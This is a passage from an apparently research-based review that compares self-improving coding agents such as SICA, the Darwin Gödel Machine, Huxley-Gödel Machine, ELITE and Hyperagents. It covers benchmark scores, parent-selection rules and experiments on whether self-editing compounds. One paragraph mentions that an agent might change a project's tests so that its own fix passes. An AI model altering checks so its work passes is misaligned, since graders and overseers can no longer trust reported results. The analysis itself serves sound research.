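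Anthropic tried several methods of editing files and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives a piece of existing text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the existing text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the tool returns an error and the model can try again. Its developers also noticed that the model sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so they made the tool require full paths. This removed a source of failure without improving the model's reasoning.

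OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did slightly better. Neubig and Wang, in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, report 53% on the full benchmark with the same version of Claude. Besides the new model, they list two improvements much like SICA's own edits: a more precise way for the model to call tools, and fixes that make it easier to move between folders. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, notes that OpenHands ranked third on the public leaderboard in late December 2024, while Anthropic's entry ranked ninth.

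An agent with the same model scored lower, at 38%, on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, for a total cost of $67. If that covered all 500 tasks, it comes to about 13 cents each. Version 0 of SICA spent an average of $1.91 per problem across its benchmarks and solved 17% of its repair tasks, so a small budget does not explain its low score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest comparison to SICA's starting point. Its first agent also had a shell tool and a file tool that could only overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues report that this agent scored 20% and its best descendant scored 50%.

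| Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Who designed the scaffold | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, version 0 | People | 17% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, first agent | People | 20% |
| Agent on Princeton's leaderboard | People | 38% |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | People | 49% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best agent | Mostly the agent | 50% |
| SICA, version 15 | Mostly the agent | 51% |
| OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 | People | 53% |

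Anthropic's agent and the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent both paired one model with a shell tool and a file tool, but their scores differ by 29 points, which is about the size of SICA's entire gain. One obvious difference is that Anthropic's file tool could replace a short piece of text. The prompts and stopping rules also differed, so the editing tool may not account for the whole gap.

Zhang and colleagues also compare two of their own agents whose latest edits were both supposed to allow smaller changes to files. One edit kept the old overwriting command and added options for changing numbered lines or replacing text, and the resulting agent scored 23.3%. The other edit removed the overwriting command and added string replacement, with the same rule that the text must occur exactly once, and the resulting agent scored 40.5%.

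The second agent had also inherited a way to view part of a file, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the editors. But the result may explain why SICA's first smart editor did not raise its repair score, which fell from 17% to 14%. A tool for small edits is useful only if the model can use it reliably, and the model may not be able to do that with an early design.

### Why the comparison is inexact

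SICA's score comes from 50 tasks, while OpenHands attempted all 500. The choice of tasks has some effect on scores even in larger samples. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenHands solves 53.0% of the full benchmark but 51.0% of the 200 tasks they used for their best agents. On 50 tasks the sampling error is about 7 points, so SICA's last version could be somewhat better or worse than either human-built agent.

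The agents also worked under different conditions. Anthropic's agent could continue for hundreds of steps, while SICA had to stop after five minutes. This favours Anthropic's agent, so SICA's final score is more impressive than it looks. But SICA could consult o3-mini on difficult problems, while Anthropic's agent used only Claude.

Small differences in instructions can also matter. Epoch AI, which runs its own SWE-bench Verified evaluations, tells models not to change a project's tests. Otherwise, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, and a sensible fix would then fail the original tests used for grading. Anthropic found cases in which the model behaved correctly but its solution failed because of faults in the test setup. Unless two teams fix the same faults, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to their agents.

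These problems could shift a score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the 32-point gap between version 0 of SICA and Anthropic's simple agent. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI write that the scaffold affects results on this benchmark as much as the model's abilities do. SICA's first scaffold was unusually weak for its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored only 17%. Its final scaffold was about as good as those experienced developers had built several months earlier. Finding most of the necessary tools without human help is a real achievement, but a developer who started from Anthropic's two tools would have had much less to gain.

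### How far the gain can be divided

Better reasoning probably contributed little. None of the listed edits aimed to improve it, the LiveCodeBench score hardly changed, and the additions in the second run had only a marginal effect. It may still have contributed something, because the list omits the last edit and a model that spends less time copying files can spend more time reasoning about the bug.

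Tools and speed are much harder to separate. With a five-minute limit, a slow editing tool makes the agent fail tasks it could otherwise solve. "SICA got a better editor" and "SICA stopped running out of time" may therefore describe the same improvement. The times per problem suggest that speed was not the only factor, and the two editors in the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that reliability matters too. Neither piece of evidence shows how much each factor contributed.

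An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, could give a much better answer. Versions 0 and 15 would each attempt 100 tasks that SICA had never used, first with five minutes per task and then with an hour. If the extra time brought version 0 close to version 15, the gain came mostly from speed. If version 0 stayed near 20%, its tools were limiting it in some way other than speed. The five-minute tests would cost about $700 and would also show whether the gain holds on new tasks. If the hour-long attempts cost twice as much, all four tests would cost about $2,200.

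Testing two more agents would help isolate the effect of the tools. The first would be version 0 with only version 15's editor and symbol finder added. The second would be version 15 without those tools but with the same prompts and routing. If the first scored about as well as version 15 and the second fell back towards 17%, better reasoning could explain almost none of the improvement.

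## Other teams' tests of building on the best scorer

SICA always builds on its highest-ranked version. This rule protected the main run from its worst edits, but Robeyns and colleagues never compared it with another selection rule. Other teams have since tested it, or similar rules, with different starting agents and newer models.

### A re-run of SICA's rule

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared SICA with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a new method of their own. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a *clade*, an ancestor and all its descendants.

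All three methods began with the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple two-tool agent. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, with a limit of one hour per attempt. Each method could use up to 800 evaluations, each being one agent's attempt at one task. The team also used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, where a large Qwen3-Coder model made the edits and a small one attempted the exercises.

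| Best agent from | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved | Polyglot | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 of 60 | 20.3% | 12 of 59 |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 32 | 27.1% | 16 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 34 | 30.5% | 18 |

(The 59 is an inference from the Polyglot percentages, all of which fit a set of that size.)

SICA's rule produced better agents on both benchmarks, but both rivals beat it by very few tasks. The new method's lead over SICA is four tasks on SWE-bench Verified and three on Polyglot. In the best case for the new method, its agent solved every SWE-bench Verified task that SICA's agent solved, plus four more. If the two agents were equally good, each of those four tasks was equally likely to be solved by either agent alone, and the chance of the same agent solving all four would be one in eight. Even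 in this case, the lead could be due to luck.

SICA's own gain of six tasks is only a little more reliable. If the new agent solved six extra tasks and lost none, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 32. If it gained seven and lost one, the chance is about one in 14. The agent was also the top scorer of its run, and picking the top scorer favours versions that got lucky.

SICA didn't finish its run on SWE-bench Verified. After 360 evaluations, its editing sessions repeatedly failed because the text sent to the model exceeded the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. SICA tests each version on every task, so 360 evaluations cover only six full tests. Its 50% score comes from less than half the budget. On Polyglot, it used the full budget and still came last. That run took 572 CPU-hours, compared with 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 347 for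 the new method.

The re-run reproduces little of SICA beyond its way of choosing a parent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one sub-agent in the original loop studied the archive and proposed a change, another wrote the code, and independent verification followed. The re-run's starting agent had no sub-agents, which may be why it overflowed its context. SICA's sub-agents passed back only short results to avoid this. Wang and colleagues describe SICA as choosing by benchmark performance alone, but the original ranking gave half its weight to cost and time.

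In the re-run, each version attempted the tasks with GPT-5 mini but edited itself with GPT-5. A tool that helps the weaker model may do little for the stronger one, which made the task score a less direct measure of how well a version could edit itself.

The starting agent already solved 40% of tasks, and it had an hour per attempt, so a slow editor would make it fail far fewer tasks than under SICA's five-minute limit. The 10-point gain is therefore not a failed replication of the original rise of 30 points or more.

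### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues argue that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine look at the wrong number. What matters for a search is an agent's metaproductivity, the promise of its descendants. They define the clade version of it as

CMP(a) = expected value of the highest score in a's clade when the budget runs out

where *a* is an agent and its clade includes *a* itself. Nobody can know this value during a run, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

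estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

In an invented example, a starting agent has two children, A and B, and each of those has two children. Every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Solved | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 14 | 70% | 33/60 = 55% |
| A1 | A | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| A2 | A | 10 | 50% | 50% |
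| B | Start | 10 | 50% | 35/60 = 58% |
| B1 | B | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| B2 | B | 13 | 65% | 65% |

SICA's rule would edit A again, because 70% is the highest score. By the clade estimate, B2, B1 and B all rank above A, whose children both scored lower than A. A may have been lucky, or its code may be hard to build on. In a real SICA run, B would never have had children to show what it could lead to, since A outscored it from the start.

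Pooling the results also reduces noise. A1 and A2 inherit most of A's code, so testing them partly retests that code, as testing version 9's descendants did for version 9 in the original run.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit. It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is centred near the agent's clade estimate and is wider when the clade has few results, so an agent with a mediocre record on five tasks has a fair chance of being chosen, much higher than one with the same record on 200 tasks. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

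The paper proves that a program with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that each edit uses the same amount of resources. The proof does not show how well an estimate of CMP based on a few dozen attempts will work.

### Does a high score predict good descendants?

Wang and colleagues checked their argument on the finished runs. For each method, they report the correlation between the measure used to choose parents and the best score that any of a parent's descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

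| Guide for choosing parents | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA's runs | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's runs | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The team excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the clade estimate, so that it wouldn't include the result it was meant to predict. In the invented tree, the prediction for B would use only B1's 60%, and the outcome would be B2's 65%.

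These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation is 0.512 on SWE-bench Verified, barely above SICA's 0.444, but it rises to 0.873 on Polyglot.

SICA's correlations of 0.444 and 0.274 are also weak evidence about whether its rule picks good parents because of how the search works. If a search always edits the best version so far, each new parent is a child of the previous one, so all the parents, except possibly the last, share the same best descendant. In the reconstructed family tree of the original run, all seven parents have version 14 as their best-scoring descendant, at 53%, so there is no variation for a score to predict. It's hard to see how a strictly greedy run could produce a clearly positive correlation unless the calculation also gave some value to agents without children.

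A search that sometimes edits weaker agents gives better evidence because it explores more branches. Zhang and colleagues found two agents in the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent that scored below their parents but had later descendants that set new records. SICA would have abandoned both because it builds only on the best scorer.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the choice of parent. The team formed four pools, each with four agents evolved by different methods. Every agent produced three children by the same procedure, and the team measured how much better the children did than their parent on held-out tasks. The highest scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools.

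This is weak evidence against SICA's rule, because with four agents per pool it would happen almost a third of the time if scores and potential were unrelated. The measure also puts high-scoring parents at a disadvantage. An agent that scores 70% and has children averaging 71% counts as less productive than one that scores 50% and has children averaging 55%, although the first family is more useful in a search for the best agent. *Beneath the Surface* didn't run SICA, but on coding tasks the existing selection rules it examined picked the agent with the most room for improvement 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. On banking-service tasks, they did so only 9% to 18% of the time.

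Giving parents credit for their children can also backfire. In *Organon*, a system in which an agent designs its own search for better programs, one run rated each lineage by the higher of its own score and its best child's. According to *Organon* (2026), this kept a parent rated at 1.13× ahead of a candidate rated at 2.85× and led to the two worst results of the batch. The agent then cut the weight of productivity to 5%. A clade average would be less prone to this problem, because one high-scoring child raises an average less than it raises a maximum.

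The Huxley-Gödel Machine's better results may not come from metaproductivity. SICA runs each new version on the full set of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one attempt at a time and can drop an agent early. Its rule for when to create a new agent allows about 55 agents in 800 evaluations, while SICA's full tests allow 13. With about four times as many edits to choose from, even a crude way of picking parents might have found a better agent. The published comparison doesn't include an experiment that combines SICA's choice of parent with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of testing, which would separate the two effects.

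### The evolved agent on other tasks

Wang and colleagues also tested an evolved agent on tasks outside the search. This agent came from a longer search, with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They removed the file-editing tool from the starting agent, leaving only the shell, and raised the time limit to five hours. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks. The search raised the score to 61.4%, or 41 more tasks.

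In the shorter experiment, the agent with two tools and one hour had solved 40% of its tasks with the same model. That figure and the starting score come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but two simple changes made by people may have improved the agent as much as the search did.

The team then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They removed the 93 tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. Of the remaining 207, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the evolved one 40.1%, a difference of 11 tasks. The gain was 5.3 points on these new tasks, compared with 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search. This suggests that most of what such a search finds is useful beyond its own test set, at least for tasks of the same kind.

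On these 207 tasks, the evolved agent also solved one more task than SWE-agent, the leading human-built scaffold, when both used GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 48.8%, again one task ahead of the best verified entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. So the scaffold still worked well with a model it hadn't been developed for. The comparison has no result for the starting agent with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the 48.8% is due to the scaffold.

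On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a benchmark of more recent problems, the agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini. The previous best on the leaderboard was 24.7%.

### Twelve runs with held-out tasks

Most of the experiments so far report one run of each method, so they can't show how much the outcome varies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) ran each method twelve times in each of four settings and scored the results on held-out tasks. Each setting paired one of two models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o) with one of two benchmarks (Polyglot or HumanEval+, a collection of short Python exercises).

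The scaffold was only a system prompt and a loop that wrote a solution, ran the unit tests and retried once. Each run began with 96 trial edits, which the team used to fit its prediction formulas. In each of the 24 rounds that followed, the model proposed eight edits, divided among the four best versions so far, and the method chose one to carry out and test.

One of the methods chose edits by the parent's score alone, so in practice it always took an edit to the best version in the archive. This is close to SICA's rule, except that the ranking didn't include cost or time. The model wrote each edit in reply to a short instruction, so improving the scaffold probably didn't give it better tools for the next edit, whereas in SICA it did.

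The table gives the average success rates on held-out tasks, of which there were 100 from HumanEval+ and 145 from Polyglot.

| Method | HumanEval+, Claude | Polyglot, Claude | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 trial edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Parent's score | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
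| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Parent's score and content of the edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

Building on the best scorer raised the success rate by 3.0 points in three settings and by 1.0 in the fourth. Judging by the spread between runs, the 1.0-point gain could easily be chance, but the others are probably real. The gains are far smaller than SICA's, though this scaffold had no slow file editor to replace, and its exercises don't require searching a large codebase.

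None of the 96 trial edits was more than two steps from the starting scaffold, and the team picked the best one by its results on just 16 tasks. Across the four settings, that edit did as well on average as the version produced by 24 further rounds of building on the best scorer. In these experiments, then, trying many edits and keeping a good one helped about as much as accumulating edits.

Some selection is clearly necessary, because an edit taken at random did not improve the score on average. In the first round, every proposal has the same parent, so the parent-score method cannot rank them and takes the earliest. The resulting versions scored between 0.6 points below and 0.2 points above the starting scaffold.

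Huxley-Gödel selection beat the parent-score method by 0.9 to 3.6 points. It didn't need the trial edits and used that part of the budget for the search, so it tested 144 or 176 new versions, compared with 24 for the parent-score method. As in the paper that introduced Huxley-Gödel selection, it is hard to tell whether the gain came from better choices or more attempts.

The cleanest comparison is with the method in the last row, which had the same 96 trial edits and 24 rounds. Its formula combined the parent's score with eight numbers derived from the text of the proposed edit. It beat the parent's score alone in all four settings, by 1.3 to 5.4 points. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, Darzi and colleagues put the difference at 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 5.0. For Claude on the same benchmark, the interval includes zero. A parent's score is the same for every edit proposed to that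 parent, so it can't help choose among those edits.

### Leaving out the scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, remove task scores from the search altogether. Five of them also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their method, ELITE, prompts the model for seven different improvements to the current agent, the parent, and builds each one into a separate version. Automatic checks discard versions that don't compile or load their tools. The model then reads the code of the remaining versions, selects compatible changes, and writes them into one new agent. If this agent passes a second set of checks, it becomes the next parent.

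In one case, a version among the seven reported whether a shell command had failed, and another could read very long output without timing out, but neither could do both. The combined agent returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct failure code. A rule that keeps only one version would have lost one of these improvements, at least for that round.

The team ran ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine three times each with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They cite SICA but didn't run it. The two Gödel machines used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, to guide their searches. ELITE received no benchmark results. The last row of the table shows a variant of ELITE that the team ran once.

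| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the top-scoring child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE came within two tasks of the methods that had practised on those same tasks. It cost about $8 per search, compared with $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the other two benchmarks, which had 50 tasks each, ELITE's agents improved while its rivals' agents hardly changed. The results were less clear-cut with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, because the rivals gained up to eight points on those two benchmarks, though ELITE still gained more.

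The Huxley-Gödel Machine showed almost no transfer here, despite the gain of 5.3 points in its own paper. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference, since SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified both come from the original SWE-bench, while SWE-bench Pro draws on other projects.

The variant in the last row is the closest in this study to SICA's rule. In each round, it tested the seven versions on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer, without combining anything. Its final agent solved 55 of the 60 tasks, more than any other in the study's main comparison. It solved one fewer task than the starting agent on Polyglot and three more on SWE-bench Verified. One would expect this pattern if choosing by score had fitted the agent to the tasks used for choosing.

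A single run on 50 tasks can't establish that. The variant also differs importantly from SICA because it had to continue from one of the seven newest versions, even if all of them were worse than their parent, whereas SICA could go back to an older one.

In one ELITE run, the first accepted update produced most of the gain from repeated self-editing. The run again started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial agent, with its basic tools. When the team tested the intermediate agents afterwards, the first update had raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, a gain of 13 tasks out of the 16 that the whole search added. Four more updates brought the score to 86.7%, though it fell twice along the way.

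## Does it matter that the agent edits itself

Robeyns and colleagues designed SICA to edit itself so that gains in coding ability could help with later edits, "hopefully compounding". They could instead have written one competent editor, left it unchanged and used it to improve a separate agent.

### The compounding argument

The argument is a loop of four steps:

1. An edit raises the agent's benchmark score.
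2. The higher score means that the agent has become a better programmer.
3. A better programmer makes better edits to its own code.
4. Better edits raise the score further than the original agent's edits would have done.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent programs better, since luck or a close fit to the test tasks can also raise it. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that some of the skill carries over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their run on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The gain was much smaller in the other direction, with the best agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

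A better programmer also doesn't necessarily make better edits to its own code. A repair task describes the fault, but in an editing session the agent has to decide for itself what is worth changing, which the benchmarks don't test. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry but is no better at editing its own code. Coding is the most favourable case because the tests and the edits both involve programming, but even there, other teams found only a modest correlation between an agent's score and the success of its descendants.

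The underlying model, which the agent doesn't change, may also limit how much self-editing helps. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine's search raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 30.7% using o3-mini. Switching the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score to 32.0%, and the evolved agent scored only 33.3% with that model.

Finally, the easiest improvements tend to come first, so an editor could get steadily better while its edits achieve less and less. Whether the score rises or levels off therefore doesn't settle whether the improvements compound. Testing that requires a comparison with an editor that never improves.

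### The control that SICA lacks

In SICA, the highest-ranked version both supplies the code for the next edit and makes the edit. A control run would separate these roles by having version 0 make every edit to a copy of the highest-ranked version's code. The benchmarks, archive, ranking and number of rounds would stay the same.

If this run also reached 45% to 50% on the repair tasks, that would suggest self-editing added little and most of the gain came from keeping the good edits and dropping the bad ones. If it stalled at 30%, SICA's better tools would probably have helped it edit itself. Robeyns and colleagues did not do such a run, which would have cost roughly another $7,000. Each version of the experiment would also have needed several runs to rule out luck.

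The published scores are only weak evidence on whether better agents make better edits. In the reconstructed family tree, the first eight edits raised the repair score by an average of 4.1 points over the parent's, and the last seven by 0.6 points. The later editors were better at the benchmark tasks, but their edits did not bring larger gains. However, the difference between the averages is small enough to be chance, and the later versions had less room to improve.

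A smaller experiment could test the third step of the argument directly. Version 0 and version 15 would each make ten separate edits to the same code, such as version 9's, and each of the twenty resulting agents would attempt the 50 repair tasks. At about $6 per edit and $100 to test each agent, this would cost a little over $2,000.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed editor

Zhang and colleagues did include a fixed-editor control. In their main run on SWE-bench Verified, they tried 80 times to create a new agent, and a new agent joined the archive only if it could still edit code. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, then another 50 if it worked, and the strongest attempted 200 in total.

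The system draws each parent at random from the archive, with weights that favour high scores and few children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.50. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.10. A childless agent that scores 40% has a weight of 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. Even a childless agent at 20% has a weight of 0.05 and is occasionally chosen, whereas SICA would always choose the 50% agent.

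OpenAI's o1, a separate reasoning model, reads the log of a failed task and proposes an improvement, which the parent agent then carries out. The proposal step stays the same throughout the run, so the experiment tests whether better agents are better at carrying out edits, but not whether they are better at proposing them.

The control used the same random draw to choose which agent to change, but the starting agent made every edit. One arm had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. In another, which Zhang and colleagues describe as SICA's approach, the highest-scoring agent always edited itself.

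| Arm | Agent that makes the edit | Agent whose code changes | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Chosen parent | Weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | Starting agent | Weighted draw from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer only | Best scorer | Best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Latest agent | Latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

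The fixed editor gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no self-editing. In the arm without an archive, agents edited themselves in every round but gained almost nothing, so self-editing helped only when the system could also discard bad versions.

The arm closest to SICA scored about the same as the fixed editor. No arm has the starting agent always edit the best scorer's code, which is the control SICA itself lacks. Without it, the table can't show how much self-editing adds under SICA's selection rule.

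The evidence for the remaining 11-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is moderate. Each arm ran only once, and the fixed editor's best agent, which scored 39.0%, may have attempted only 60 of the 200 tasks, because agents had to score above 40% on the first 60 to attempt the rest. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors if that agent attempted 60 tasks and about 2.2 if it attempted all 200.

The Polyglot results are stronger evidence that self-editing helps. The gap in the table is only five tasks out of 50, but Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on this benchmark, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed editor's single result is nearly 13 points below that average. Self-editing probably did help, unless the fixed editor's results vary far more between runs than the full system's.

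The full system's run on SWE-bench Verified also cost more, at about $22,000, than the runs with a fixed editor or no archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Each run had 80 attempts, but the full system had more working agents to test.

### More working agents or better edits

A self-editing system can outperform a fixed editor in two ways. Its edits may raise the score by more, as the compounding argument implies. More of its attempts may also produce an agent that works at all, which gives the search more candidates.

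*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to compare a run in which the agent edited itself with one in which a fixed editor made the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the average edit changed the score by +1.1 points when the agent edited itself and by −0.7 points with the fixed editor. The effect of individual edits varied by about 7 points in both runs, and there were only 39 self-edits and 24 edits by the fixed editor, so the difference between the averages is about one standard error. After a typical self-edit, the agent solved about seven of its 58 tasks that its parent had failed, but lost about six that its parent had solved.

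Edits by better agents did not produce larger gains. The slope of gain against the parent's score was −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to +0.02. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Diminishing returns could hide some improvement in the agents' editing, but the gains show no sign of compounding.

The share of attempts that produced a working agent did differ:

| Who makes the edit | SWE-bench Verified, whole run | First half | Second half | Polyglot, whole run |
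|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 49% | 43% | 55% | 75% |
| The starting agent | 33% | 42% | 23% | 23% |

Both editing agents began at about the same level on SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent failed more often as the code it had to change became less like its own. This may be partly because its file tool could only overwrite whole files. A self-editing agent inherits any better file editor that an earlier version has built.

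This advantage of self-editing is real but limited. The share of working agents can't exceed 100%, so starting from 43%, it can grow by a factor of at most 2.3. The advantage also depends on choosing good parents. In the arm without an archive, the agents edited themselves, but only 32.5% of their attempts worked, the same share that Zhang and colleagues report for the fixed editor.

Rong He also simulated the runs, assuming that edits have no effect on average, though some help and others do harm. Keeping the better agents was enough to raise the score. The best score in the simulated self-editing runs had a median of 51%, and 90% of the runs ended between 37% and 65%. With a fixed editor, the median was 44% and the range 31% to 59%. The real results of 50% and 39% fall well within these ranges. The simulation takes its settings from the same runs, so it can't prove that this is what happened,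 but it does show that an 11-point gap could arise without the edits getting any better.

A fixed editor with good tools would be another useful control. If the starting agent had been able to replace a few lines of code reliably, it might have kept producing working agents, and much of the gap might have disappeared.

### Hyperagents

In the *Hyperagents* study, the system could also rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the tasks and another that edits the program, including the editing part. No separate model writes proposals. In the main experiments, the system did not control how parents were chosen or how agents were scored.

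Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (95% interval 23.1% to 28.0%), slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. They give no coding result for a version with a fixed editor.

The fixed-editor comparison covers two other domains, which the system worked on together for 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot as the robot learns to move. The agents practised on making the robot walk, and the final test was to raise its body as high as possible.

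| Method | Paper review (95% interval) | Robotics (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The gap between hyperagents and the fixed editor is statistically significant in both domains, but in paper review it overstates how much better the hyperagents judge papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the fixed editor never corrected this. Guessing between "accept" and "reject" should score about 0.5, and the hyperagents scored about 0.2 above that.

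The fixed editor was also unusually weak. Its entire instruction was one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase, with no goal and no mention of earlier results. The hyperagents rewrote this instruction to include a goal and a summary of past scores. A person could have done the same in a few minutes. When people wrote suitable instructions for the Darwin Gödel Machine in each domain, its results were close to the hyperagents', and the differences were not statistically significant.

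The best evidence that an editor can improve itself comes from a transfer experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from the first two domains to a new domain, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then stopped the editor from changing and let it produce 50 new task agents. The table shows how much the best of these improved on its starting agent.

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
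|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Editing part only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

When only the editing part was transferred, all five runs gained at least 0.55, compared with at most 0.13 when nothing was transferred. Both conditions began with the same task agent, so the difference must come from the editor. It had learned to record scores, keep notes on what had worked and check them before making a change, which are useful habits in any domain. However, the original editor again had a one-sentence instruction, and the task agent again started at zero because of its answer format. The experiment shows that self-editing can turn a very poor editor into a competent one.

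It is less clear that the gains continue to build on each other. In another test, transferred hyperagents that could keep rewriting themselves reached 0.640 after 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in the same number of rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents therefore improved faster but had no clear advantage at the end. The transferred editor had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds without changing itself, so there is little sign that further self-editing helped.

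A stronger starting point left less room for improvement. One run began with a human-designed mathematics grader and a transferred editor. Over 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds. They also compared methods by number of rounds, but an evolved agent could make more model calls per round than a simple one, so some of the hyperagents' advantage may come from extra computing.

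### The supply of ideas

Robeyns and colleagues say a key difficulty was getting SICA to come up with "novel, innovative, feasible and interesting" changes in each round. A poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often made the later ones worse too. It was also expensive, because SICA still had to build it and run all the benchmarks.

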